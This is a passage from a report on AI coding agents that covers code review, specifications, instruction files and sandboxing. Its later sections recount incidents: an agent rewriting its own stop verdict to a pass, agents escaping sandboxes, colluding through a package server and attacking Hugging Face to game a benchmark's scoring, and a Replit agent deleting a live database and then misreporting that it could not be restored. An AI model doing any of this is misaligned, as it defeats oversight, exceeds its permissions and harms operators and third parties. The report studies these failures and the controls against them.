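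The comments differed more in content than in length. Reviewers asked for an explanation or a reason in 31% of their opening comments on people's code but only 17% of those on agents' code. They were also much more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking a question or naming a weakness. This fits what Duma and colleagues found about instructions. Skipping the questions may save time, but a reviewer who doesn't ask why the refund function trusts its caller may never discover that the agent hadn't considered whether it should.

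Some of the extra discussion was wasted. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The reviewer later had to ask where that pull request was, and the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests.

Automated reviewers are taking over much of the work, but authors adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that human reviewers suggested. The suggestions they didn't adopt weren't necessarily wrong, since authors may ignore good advice when there is too much of it. But if the tools at He's company were similar, the low adoption rate makes the 84% automated coverage there a poor substitute for the human reviews it replaced.

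A larger study by the same group, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), used 1.02 million reviewed pull requests to compare 207 projects before and after they adopted AI reviewers. In projects that moved quickly to agent reviewers, the time to a decision had been 10.4 days per thousand lines of code and fell by 4.5 days. In projects that adopted AI gradually, it had been 8.5 days and fell by 2.5. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier language-model reviewers.

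The saving seems to come from agents inspecting the changes first. In most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer said they couldn't reproduce the bug but that "the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it. That judgment may have been fair, but it relied partly on the agent's description of the change.

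Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality, though they looked for six warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes, missing explanations and slow decisions, rather than counting bugs. Depending on how AI took part, between 78% and 94% of the reviews that involved it had at least one warning sign, compared with 69% to 76% of those by people alone. Most of the difference came from one sign, a single reviewer handling half or more of an author's changes. Any project that runs the same automated reviewer on everything will show that sign, whether or not the reviewer is good. The result is a reason to vary the reviewers, but it is little evidence of how many faults get through.

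These faster decisions don't contradict the delays at He's company, because Zhong and colleagues studied changes that agents reviewed, while He and colleagues studied changes that agents wrote. The effect of agent-written changes may also differ between open-source projects and companies. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged somewhat faster than people's even though they drew more comments, possibly because they were narrower in scope.

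### What steady merge and revert rates can show

Despite all this, the usual measures of quality at He's company changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change also fell slightly. These figures alone don't show that the missing human reviews had caught few errors.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it would stay high whether the agents wrote good code or the reviewers stopped reading it.

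Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose the shop's refund function pays some customers twice. The accounts team might discover this at the end of the month, and a developer would add the missing refund key, which the shop would record as a bug fix rather than a revert. The missing permission check might cause no trouble until a customer found it and began issuing refunds.

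The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays steady. A company that reverts 20 of its 1,000 monthly pull requests has a revert rate of 2%. If it later reverts 60 out of 3,000, the rate is still 2%, but its customers have dealt with three times as many bad changes. At He's company, reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

He and colleagues therefore looked at repairs too. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This result is mildly reassuring, but the measure excludes repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer to surface. Over the whole study, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or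 fixing new ones that agents had introduced.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. This seems right, because a sudden drop would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures. But the measures might not have shown a slow buildup of hidden faults, or of code that nobody at the company understands.

### A trial with known faults

To measure what human review contributes, researchers would need code changes with known faults and reviewers who treat those changes as ordinary work. A company could arrange this with its own agents and staff. The researchers would plant realistic faults, such as a missing permission check, in some of the agents' pull requests, and a separate control would stop those changes from reaching customers. They would randomly assign the changes to reviewers with short or long queues, and show an automated reviewer's comments to only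 half of the reviewers.

This would show what share of each kind of fault reviewers catch, how quickly that share falls as the queue grows, and whether people read less carefully when a machine has already commented. Including sound changes among the faulty ones would show how often reviewers object to good code, as METR's human-written changes did.

A catch rate still doesn't show how much harm the missed faults would do. To measure that, the company could randomly choose which of the changes it considers low-risk also go to a person after automated review, then trace a year of incidents and repairs back to the two groups. The result would apply only to low-risk code, which companies are most tempted to leave unread, and not to code like the refund function.

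Such a trial is feasible. Suppose that human review lowers the share of changes that cause an incident from 3% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group. He's company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could probably collect enough low-risk ones within a few months.

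## Whether a prior specification improves the code and binds the agent

Reviewers who can't keep up would benefit if the code had fewer faults. Supporters of specification-driven development expect a written specification to prevent many faults, but it can do so only if it leads to better code and the agent follows it. Most experiments on these two conditions date from 2026.

### A fixed specification of 267 words

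Dhuri tested a short specification, the same for every task, that listed rules an experienced engineer in finance or healthcare would know. For example, code must handle money in exact decimals or whole cents, and any operation that might be retried must check for a unique key before it takes effect. Five models wrote code for 50 tasks, once from the task description alone and once with the specification placed before it. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance and kept each model's first answer, which ruled out rerunning tasks after disappointing results.

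Nine small programs then each searched the code for one kind of defect. They found 148 defects in the code written without the specification and 23 in the code written with it.

| Model | Defects without the specification | Defects with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 91% |
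| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 67% |

The models with the most defects improved the most in absolute numbers, and Dhuri suggests this is because the specification supplies the discipline they lack. But a model that starts with 12 defects can't end up with 35 fewer, and the percentage changes show no clear pattern.

The specification named the same defects that the nine programs checked for, so the experiment partly measured whether models follow instructions. Bandit, a security scanner developed by people unconnected with the study, reported 53 issues of medium or high severity in code written without the specification and 11 in code written with it. This gives the result some independent support.

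More importantly, Dhuri didn't test whether the code worked. A refund function could use whole cents, check for a duplicate key and still refund the wrong amount. Dhuri cites work by Dai and colleagues in which several techniques made generated code more secure partly by deleting the vulnerable lines or producing unrelated code. Nearly all of the complete outputs in Dhuri's study compiled, but that doesn't show that they worked correctly. The models also wrote each answer in a single attempt without running the code, and an agent that tests its own work might have caught some of these defects unaided.

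For the shop, this specification would probably prevent the duplicate refund and the rounding error, because it has a rule against each. It wouldn't cover who may issue refunds or how the agent should treat gift vouchers, because a specification that has to fit every task can't include rules specific to one task.

### Rebuilding a program and adding a feature

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agent's code worked, using ProgramBench, a set of 200 command-line programs. The agent receives a program's documentation and a runnable copy whose code it can't read, and has to rebuild the program from scratch. Hidden tests then compare the new program's behavior with the original's.

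Normally one agent explores the program and writes code as it goes. In SpecFirst, one agent only explores. It tries empty inputs, conflicting options and deliberate errors, and writes down what the program does. A second agent then writes the code with that document at hand.

| Model | Tests passed without a specification | Tests passed with one | Relative gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
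| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 21.3% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 14.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 10.4% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 6.9% | 51% |

The absolute gains are 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The share of nearly complete programs rose more. With GPT-5.5, the share that passed at least 90% of their tests tripled, from 5.5% to 16.5%.

Given the extra cost, the second agent may have helped simply by adding computation. Chen and colleagues reply that the single agents never reached their limit of 1,000 turns and stopped on their own after a median of 22 to 177, depending on the model. A higher limit therefore wouldn't have helped. But an instruction to keep exploring, or a second attempt at the whole task, might have produced some of the same gain, and the study tested neither.

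The specification in this experiment also came from a working program rather than a person. This approach suits a company replacing an old system whose behavior it wants to keep. A developer who wants a new refund function has no existing program to run and copy, and the hard part is deciding what the function should do.

*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary job, adding a feature to an existing project. Its method turns the design into checks that run against the code. Some test whether the necessary parts exist and connect to each other, and others test whether they behave correctly. The agent sees which checks fail and keeps revising the code.

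On 30 tasks, the agent passed an average of 70.7% of the required tests with these specifications and 62.6% without them. Each figure has a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. The results without specifications are identical to those of a plain agent, mini-SWE-agent, which Wang and colleagues also ran on a larger set of 200 tasks. On the larger set, CodeSpec passed 49.9% of the tests and the plain agent 43.4%, with standard deviations of 2.8 points. This is better evidence of a gain, but the gain is modest. CodeSpec completed 28 of the 200 tasks in full, and the plain agent completed 25 for a little over half the cost.

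These specifications are also tests, so some of the improvement may come from giving the agent more tests to run rather than from settling the design beforehand.

### Instruction files that made no measurable difference

Many developers give their agents a standing file of instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that covers conventions, architecture and how to run the tests. If writing things down helps in general, these files should help too.

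*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 real tasks from three Python projects. Each agent attempted its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 graded runs. A run counted as a pass if its code passed hidden tests from the original change.

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
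| The project's own file, always in view | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages that the agent could consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the difference is one run out of 45. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that a design of this size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed every attempt regardless of the file.

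A larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich had similar results. According to Dhuri, it found that instruction files didn't generally improve agents' success, whether developers or models had written them. Some files reduced success, and using the files added more than 20% to the cost.

Garg controlled for the extra time a model spends on a problem when it writes a specification before coding, since that time alone might help. As Dhuri summarizes the study, asking the model to reason first, without a specification, reproduced much of the apparent gain on easy tasks. Garg's own account, InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, reports a benefit from writing the specification and then generating the code from it in a fresh step, instead of including it in the prompt. A specification didn't help reviewers find more bugs. It made them more confident and let them tie each objection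 to a particular clause, but it took measurable time.

Dhuri had no reason-first control and acknowledges that extra deliberation could explain part of the 148-to-23 result. It probably can't explain all of it, because thinking longer about a payment task gives a model no particular reason to check for a unique key, whereas having just read the rule does.

### Whether constraints help where general guidance doesn't

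To reconcile the results, Dhuri proposes that text improves the code only if it states what must be true of the code. A specification does this, while most instruction files describe how a team works.

In a study by Blain and Noiseux that Dhuri cites, a general request for good security practice lowered the rate of vulnerable code by only four points. Khatri found one case in which a specific fact in an instruction file changed what an agent did. One project's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. The warning saved time but had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct.

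Dhuri also points to two tasks whose descriptions already drew attention to time zones. The models made no detectable time-zone mistakes on these tasks in either version, so no treatment could have improved the count. Dhuri instead attributes the specification's lack of effect to the constraint already being in the descriptions.

However, general guidance sometimes helps a lot, at least when it concerns something the model can do but doesn't do by default. In the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier, one general sentence about avoiding vulnerabilities nearly doubled the share of working, secure code for one model.

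The studies also measured different things. Dhuri counted nine kinds of defect, while Khatri counted runs that passed a project's tests. If no test checks for rounding, a list of constraints could remove every rounding error without changing the pass rate. Dhuri's specification might therefore have shown no effect in Khatri's experiment, and Khatri's instruction files might have reduced defects that the tests didn't detect.

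Khatri argues that the agents failed because they lacked skill, not information that a file could supply. One example makes this distinction look less sharp. The task required a program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, but a specification could also state the requirement in one sentence. No general instruction file would contain that sentence, because it applies to a single feature, and Khatri leaves open whether task-specific instructions would help.

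Dhuri's proposal is therefore plausible but untested, because nobody has yet given the same agents both kinds of text on the same tasks. Dhuri plans something close to that comparison, which is to deliver the 267 words through an AGENTS.md file to agents that can run their code.

### Projects that write better specifications

Observational studies cover real projects instead of benchmark tasks. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, such as whether requirements were unambiguous and whether they were verifiable. They then compared the projects in the top and bottom thirds.

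| Median | Bottom third | Top third |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Likely bugs per thousand lines, from a code scanner | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand lines, from the same scanner | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Commits | 439 | 942 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

The lower share of bug-fix commits in the first row does not by itself show that careful specifications reduce bugs, because a share can fall when a project fixes fewer bugs or when it does more of everything else. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of 90 bug-fix commits for a typical project in the bottom third and 110 for one in the top third. The scanner found almost the same density of bugs in both groups, and the difference was not statistically significant.

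Another possible explanation is the number of contributors. A project with a dozen contributors is more likely to have people who review changes, maintain the tests and care about documentation. Those people would improve both the specifications and the code, even if the specifications had no effect on the code. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge that causation may also run in reverse, since projects with more contributors may put more effort into their specifications. Every project in the sample had specifications, so the comparison can't show how any of them would have done without them.

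Hill's study of 88,052 pull requests is much larger but defines the practice more loosely. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) explains that Hill looked for signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request description. A linked issue may contain a single sentence, so the study provides little evidence about the documents that Kiro or Spec Kit produce. It also has the same problem as the comparison of repositories, because developers who link their changes to an issue are probably more careful in other ways.

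Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built specification tools, and analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. Most interviewees found that specifications made agents more reliable, but none could separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. One team that had compared specification-driven work with another approach reported on Reddit that the specification-driven work used two to three times as many tokens (the units in which providers charge for models) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

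### Whether agents do what the text requires

When Böckeler tried Spec Kit in September 2025, the agent wrote notes on the existing classes as it researched the code. Later it mistook those notes for a request and generated the same classes again. At other times it followed instructions too eagerly, for example by taking one of the project's standing principles much too far. Models have improved a lot since then, but newer tests still find gaps.

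Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests from their experiment to find the cause of each failure. The most common cause, behind 26 failures, was that the second agent did not follow a specification that described the behavior correctly and completely. In one common pattern, the program listed a command in its help text and then rejected it. Another 20 failures came from specifications that omitted a behavior, described it incorrectly or were too vague. The remaining four came from problems with the test environment.

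The ANCHOR benchmark directly tests whether agents follow rules about which files to change, what order to work in, how to check the result, which tools to use and what to report. According to Abdo and Brom's summary of the results, the best system followed 70.1% of the individual rules, but all the rules were followed in only 19.0% of tasks.

The two figures conflict less than they appear to. If an agent follows each rule 70% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will follow all of five rules in about 17% of tasks. Even at 95% per rule, it would follow all five only about 77% of the time. The shop's specification has five requirements, and breaking any one could cost the shop money. Longer specifications make full compliance even less likely, and Dhuri cites a study by Dente and colleagues in which agents also followed structural rules less faithfully as the number of rules grew.

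Agents exceed their instructions much less often when told plainly what is off limits. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended with a passage stating what the agent was and wasn't authorized to do, it never went beyond the request. When they removed only that passage, it did so in 17.1% of runs. This matches what Yang and colleagues found when they added the missing limits to ambiguous requests, and it is probably the best evidence that a few written sentences can restrain an agent. Qu and colleagues also conclude that a test that states the limits measures whether an agent can match its actions to a text, not whether it would recognize a limit that nobody had written down.

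### An agent that judged its own compliance

Abdo and Brom themselves studied how the workflow described earlier performed in practice. The workflow's coordinating agent checks for changes to files that no task listed, and is instructed to stop if it finds any. The records cover nine pieces of work in seven projects from September and October 2026. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a paper instead of software.

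The coordinating agent ran 247 checks, flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped because of them in four. The agents carrying out the tasks caused few of the problems:

| Cause of the flagged change | Checks |
|---|---|
| A program that synchronizes files with the cloud | 6 |
| The coordinating agent, mostly at the authors' request | 3 |
| A verification command that rebuilt files its task hadn't listed | 1 |
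| An agent that ran an extra check on its own initiative | 1 |

Most of the seven failures to stop did little harm. In three cases the coordinating agent recorded a reason and carried on, and in two the work stopped anyway because a task had failed its verification. In a more troubling case, the agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change that verdict to a pass. The script altered the wrong line, so the original entry survived, but the work continued without any message from the authors.

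An ordinary program would have stopped all 11 times, including six times because of the synchronization program. The authors might soon have tired of that and loosened the rule, but they could then have exempted the synchronized files openly. The agent instead made its own exceptions case by case.

The count of 11 is also too low. Abdo and Brom found more undeclared changes in checks that the agent had marked as clean, and at least three cases where it took a new inventory that absorbed changes made outside any task. They had no comparison without the rules, so they can't say whether the file lists kept the other agents to the listed files. They also designed and used the workflow they studied, and Claude Code did much of the analysis.

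Dhruv and colleagues' study of scientific software, which Abdo and Brom cite, shows the difference between stating a limit and enforcing it. Some of the study's agents worked in loops whose maximum length appeared only in the prompt, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30. In another workflow, a program enforced the limit.

Turning the specification into executable checks may have a similar effect on the code. Wang and colleagues compared CodeSpec with a version that kept the same design as ordinary text. On tasks with instructions under 3,000 words, the two did about equally well. On those between 3,000 and 5,000 words, the agent passed 71.8% of the tests with executable specifications and 43.8% with text. These groups come from a set of 30 tasks, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But it makes sense that an agent loses track of a long document more easily than it ignores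 a failing check.

### Who reads the specifications

Agents usually write the first draft of the specification, and someone also has to check that it is right. Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug and received four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit produced many repetitive markdown files, and she wrote that she would rather review code. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run the tool and review the files.

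Agarwal and colleagues found that most users of these tools read specifications only in part or had another agent read them. Those who read them in full mostly worked in organizations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the 266 popular and active repositories they analyzed, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, so these figures only weakly suggest that the files received little human attention.

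Reading only part of a specification can be sensible, because the problem statement and acceptance criteria matter more than the rest, much of which is background for the agent. The risk is greatest when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, because all three can contain the same misreading. Agarwal and colleagues report that most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a problem. This doesn't prove that their code had fewer defects, but it suggests that a person with only 20 minutes should spend them on the acceptance criteria or the agent's tests.

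### Specifications that go out of date

In the same repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, but this figure overstates how much developers neglect them. OpenSpec moves the file for each completed change into an archive, and the researchers' method lost a file's earlier history whenever it moved. Developers also often combine several edits into one commit. Many of the files describe a single past change and aren't meant to be revised. In OpenSpec projects, archived changes outnumbered lasting specifications by about three to one.

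The interviews are better evidence that specifications stop matching the code. Most participants had seen this happen, either because the agent departed from the specification or because someone later changed the code without updating the specification. Someone making an urgent repair to the refund function, for example, is unlikely to start by editing the specification.

Too much detail probably speeds up the decay. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail, based on a language model's judgments of a sample of 1,000, although most of the toolmakers they interviewed try to keep such detail out. Users add it because the agent lacks knowledge of internal systems or because they don't trust the agent with a difficult task. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library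 versions. If a developer renames a function, a specification that uses the old name becomes wrong even though the software does the same thing.

Outdated instructions are more dangerous when agents obey them. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which an instruction file contradicted the existing code. When the agents weren't told which to trust, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. An automatic comparison can detect such a contradiction but can't determine which side is right.

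### An experiment to separate the explanations

Agarwal and colleagues propose giving agents the same tasks under three conditions: with a specification, with one that somebody wrote but withheld from the agent, and with none. Several of their participants found that drafting a specification showed them what they wanted. The withheld specification would test whether this alone improves the code, which the other experiments can't do. For example, a developer who has just decided how refunds should treat vouchers may write a better one-line prompt.

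Three more conditions would cover the other explanations. For each task, one developer would write only a prompt, and a second would write a specification and then a prompt. One agent would receive the second developer's prompt alone, and another would receive it with the specification. The remaining agents would receive the first developer's prompt with general guidance as long as the specification, the first developer's prompt with an instruction to reason first, or the second developer's prompt and specification with tests that the agent can't edit.

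| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Withheld specification against none | Writing it helps the developer think |
| Specification given against withheld | The agent makes use of the text |
| Specification given against general guidance | Requirements do more than extra words |
| Specification given against reasoning first | Requirements do more than extra thought |
| Specification with fixed tests against specification alone | Enforcement adds something to the text |

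The last three comparisons depend on good grading. If the hidden tests came from the specification, the agents that had read it would have an unfair advantage, much as in Dhuri's study. The tests should be written by a third person who knows what the customer needs but hasn't seen the specification. They should include cases that the developers may have overlooked, such as an order paid partly with a voucher, and Dhuri's defect checkers could run alongside them. The general guidance and reason-first conditions would also need a second version that uses the second developer's prompt, so that a difference between the two developers isn't mistaken for an effect of the specification.

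Khatri's estimate of 120 to 200 tasks is a reasonable minimum for detecting a 10-point effect, though differences between developers would probably increase the number needed. With 200 tasks, eight conditions and three attempts at each task per condition, the experiment would need 4,800 runs. Khatri capped each Claude Code run at $6, so at that limit the runs would cost at most $28,800. The developers' time would cost considerably more.

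To measure decay, the researchers would then have agents make a year's worth of further changes to copies of the finished projects. Some copies would have a specification that someone keeps up to date, some would have the original specification, never updated, and some would have none. If the copies with the neglected specification had more faults than those with none, teams that don't intend to maintain a specification would do better to delete it once the code is finished.

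## Whether sandboxes hold and cover the harms that matter

Unlike a specification, a sandbox doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But it protects the shop only if its limits are on, they hold, and they can prevent the harm in question. Each condition needs separate evidence. Stronger isolation doesn't help a developer who has turned the sandbox off, and no sandbox can stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its task.

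### How often developers loosen the limits

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts off. Developers also loosen approval requirements one rule at a time. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

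Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a developer who allows Python for the refund tests has also allowed a Python script that wipes the order table. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Depending on which it is, between about a quarter and a half of active users had practically switched off the prompts for shell commands.

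These figures describe approval prompts and don't measure how many sessions ran in a sandbox. A developer who turns off the prompts inside a well-configured container may be safer than one who answers them on an unprotected laptop. But Claude Code's own sandbox is off by default, so the prompts were probably the main protection in many sessions. The figures also date from before auto mode became the default. Until the developer switches to another mode, auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code and sends the commands they covered to the action classifier.

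Projects rarely state an agent's permissions in a form that software can enforce. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) studied 6,145 agent configuration files from a search of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% declared permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other automated jobs. Madatha calls this finding indicative rather than definitive, because the program that searched for the limits was fragile and the result rests on only 31 confirmed cases. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because some agent files use formats such as AGENTS.md that have no setting for permissions, and developers may set limits outside the repository. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how many agents run without limits, but it suggests that a developer who downloads a project seldom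 gets limits with it.

Projects write rules for agents in ordinary language. *ActPlane* (2026) examined 84 instruction files from 64 popular repositories and found that 64% of their 2,116 statements required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. Unless something else enforces these rules, they depend on the agent following them.

Developers tend to loosen limits over time because they notice when a limit gets in their way but not when it prevents harm. For example, once the shop's developer has let the database tests run outside the sandbox, nobody has a reason to remove the exception. A year of such exceptions can leave little of the original sandbox. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The classifier has since refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's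 sessions. Anthropic considers this evidence that the classifier is useful, though some refusals may have been false alarms.

An agent can also loosen its own limits. To test its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed internal sessions in which a model had gone beyond its task. The monitoring missed some actions, all rated low severity. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its safety limits off, although the job didn't require it.

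### Flaws that researchers found in 2026

Researchers found flaws in several companies' sandboxes in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic and Cursor each disclosed a way to escape its coding agent's sandbox and released a fixed version. In March, the security company BeyondTrust reported that data could leave a sandbox that Amazon's cloud business offered for running agents' code and had described as isolated. Amazon replied that the sandbox was working as intended, but it revised the documentation and recommended a different network setting to customers who needed stricter isolation. Customers who had relied on the old description could have lost data even if the sandbox was working as Amazon intended.

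In October, the security startup AIR reported that an agent could get data past the list of approved destinations in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. AIR's chief technology officer told Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, that Vercel needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out because it appeared to be old.

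These reports don't show how often agents escape. An agent that mistakes the order table for a test table is very unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident, so even an imperfect sandbox should stop most accidents. The flaws matter more when an attacker has hijacked the agent or when the agent is trying to escape.

### The July 2026 escape at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI looked for a way out of their sandbox. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

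Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server that could download packages from the internet (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible. Many agents that got stuck tried to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to communicate through the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company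 that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, while others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

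The sandbox had several layers, and they didn't all fail at once. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it got out through the package server, which OpenAI had deliberately left reachable. The Vercel flaw also involves an approved server passing data on. When a sandbox allows a connection to another service, its protection depends partly on that service's security.

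METR found that the agents exchanged messages in July using only the access they needed to install packages, and that the package server wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Narrower permissions would probably not have prevented this, but a separate server for each agent might have.

OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an evaluation that was misusing the package server, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Agents then overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations on July 7. It didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

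A company that uses a released coding agent is much safer. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. It also concluded that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these checks on its own systems and already knew what had happened, so the results may overstate the protection. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a noticeable risk at a large scale. If one test agent in 50 had attacked, the reduced rate would be one in 5,000, or 200 attacks in a million equally tempting tasks, though few ordinary coding tasks are that tempting.

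METR's investigation had limits too. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. The attack on OpenAI's own cluster was outside METR's scope, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed by November

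Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI required every workload in that research environment to run in a small virtual machine. It also removed the package server and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections. In August it began requiring monitoring of the agents' reasoning when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it told staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

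On September 20, another agent got out of a training sandbox through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most severe alerts, they took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

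OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environment the company built for these models and how it used its strongest models to attack the environment's boundaries. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. These results show that a virtual machine, the strongest type of isolation described earlier, may not be enough against the most capable agents.

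By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without a live internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents sandboxing as one layer alongside the model's training, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that this monitoring covers every internal use of a model with tools.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act, which accounted for most of the delay in July. *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, adds that monitoring now pauses a run automatically if the model reaches the live internet.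 According to the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that even several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model won't get out.

### Damage through valid access

An agent can do damage without escaping its sandbox if someone has given it access to the live system. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and hosts software, had deleted his project's live database even though he had told it not to make changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent could work without touching customers'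 data.

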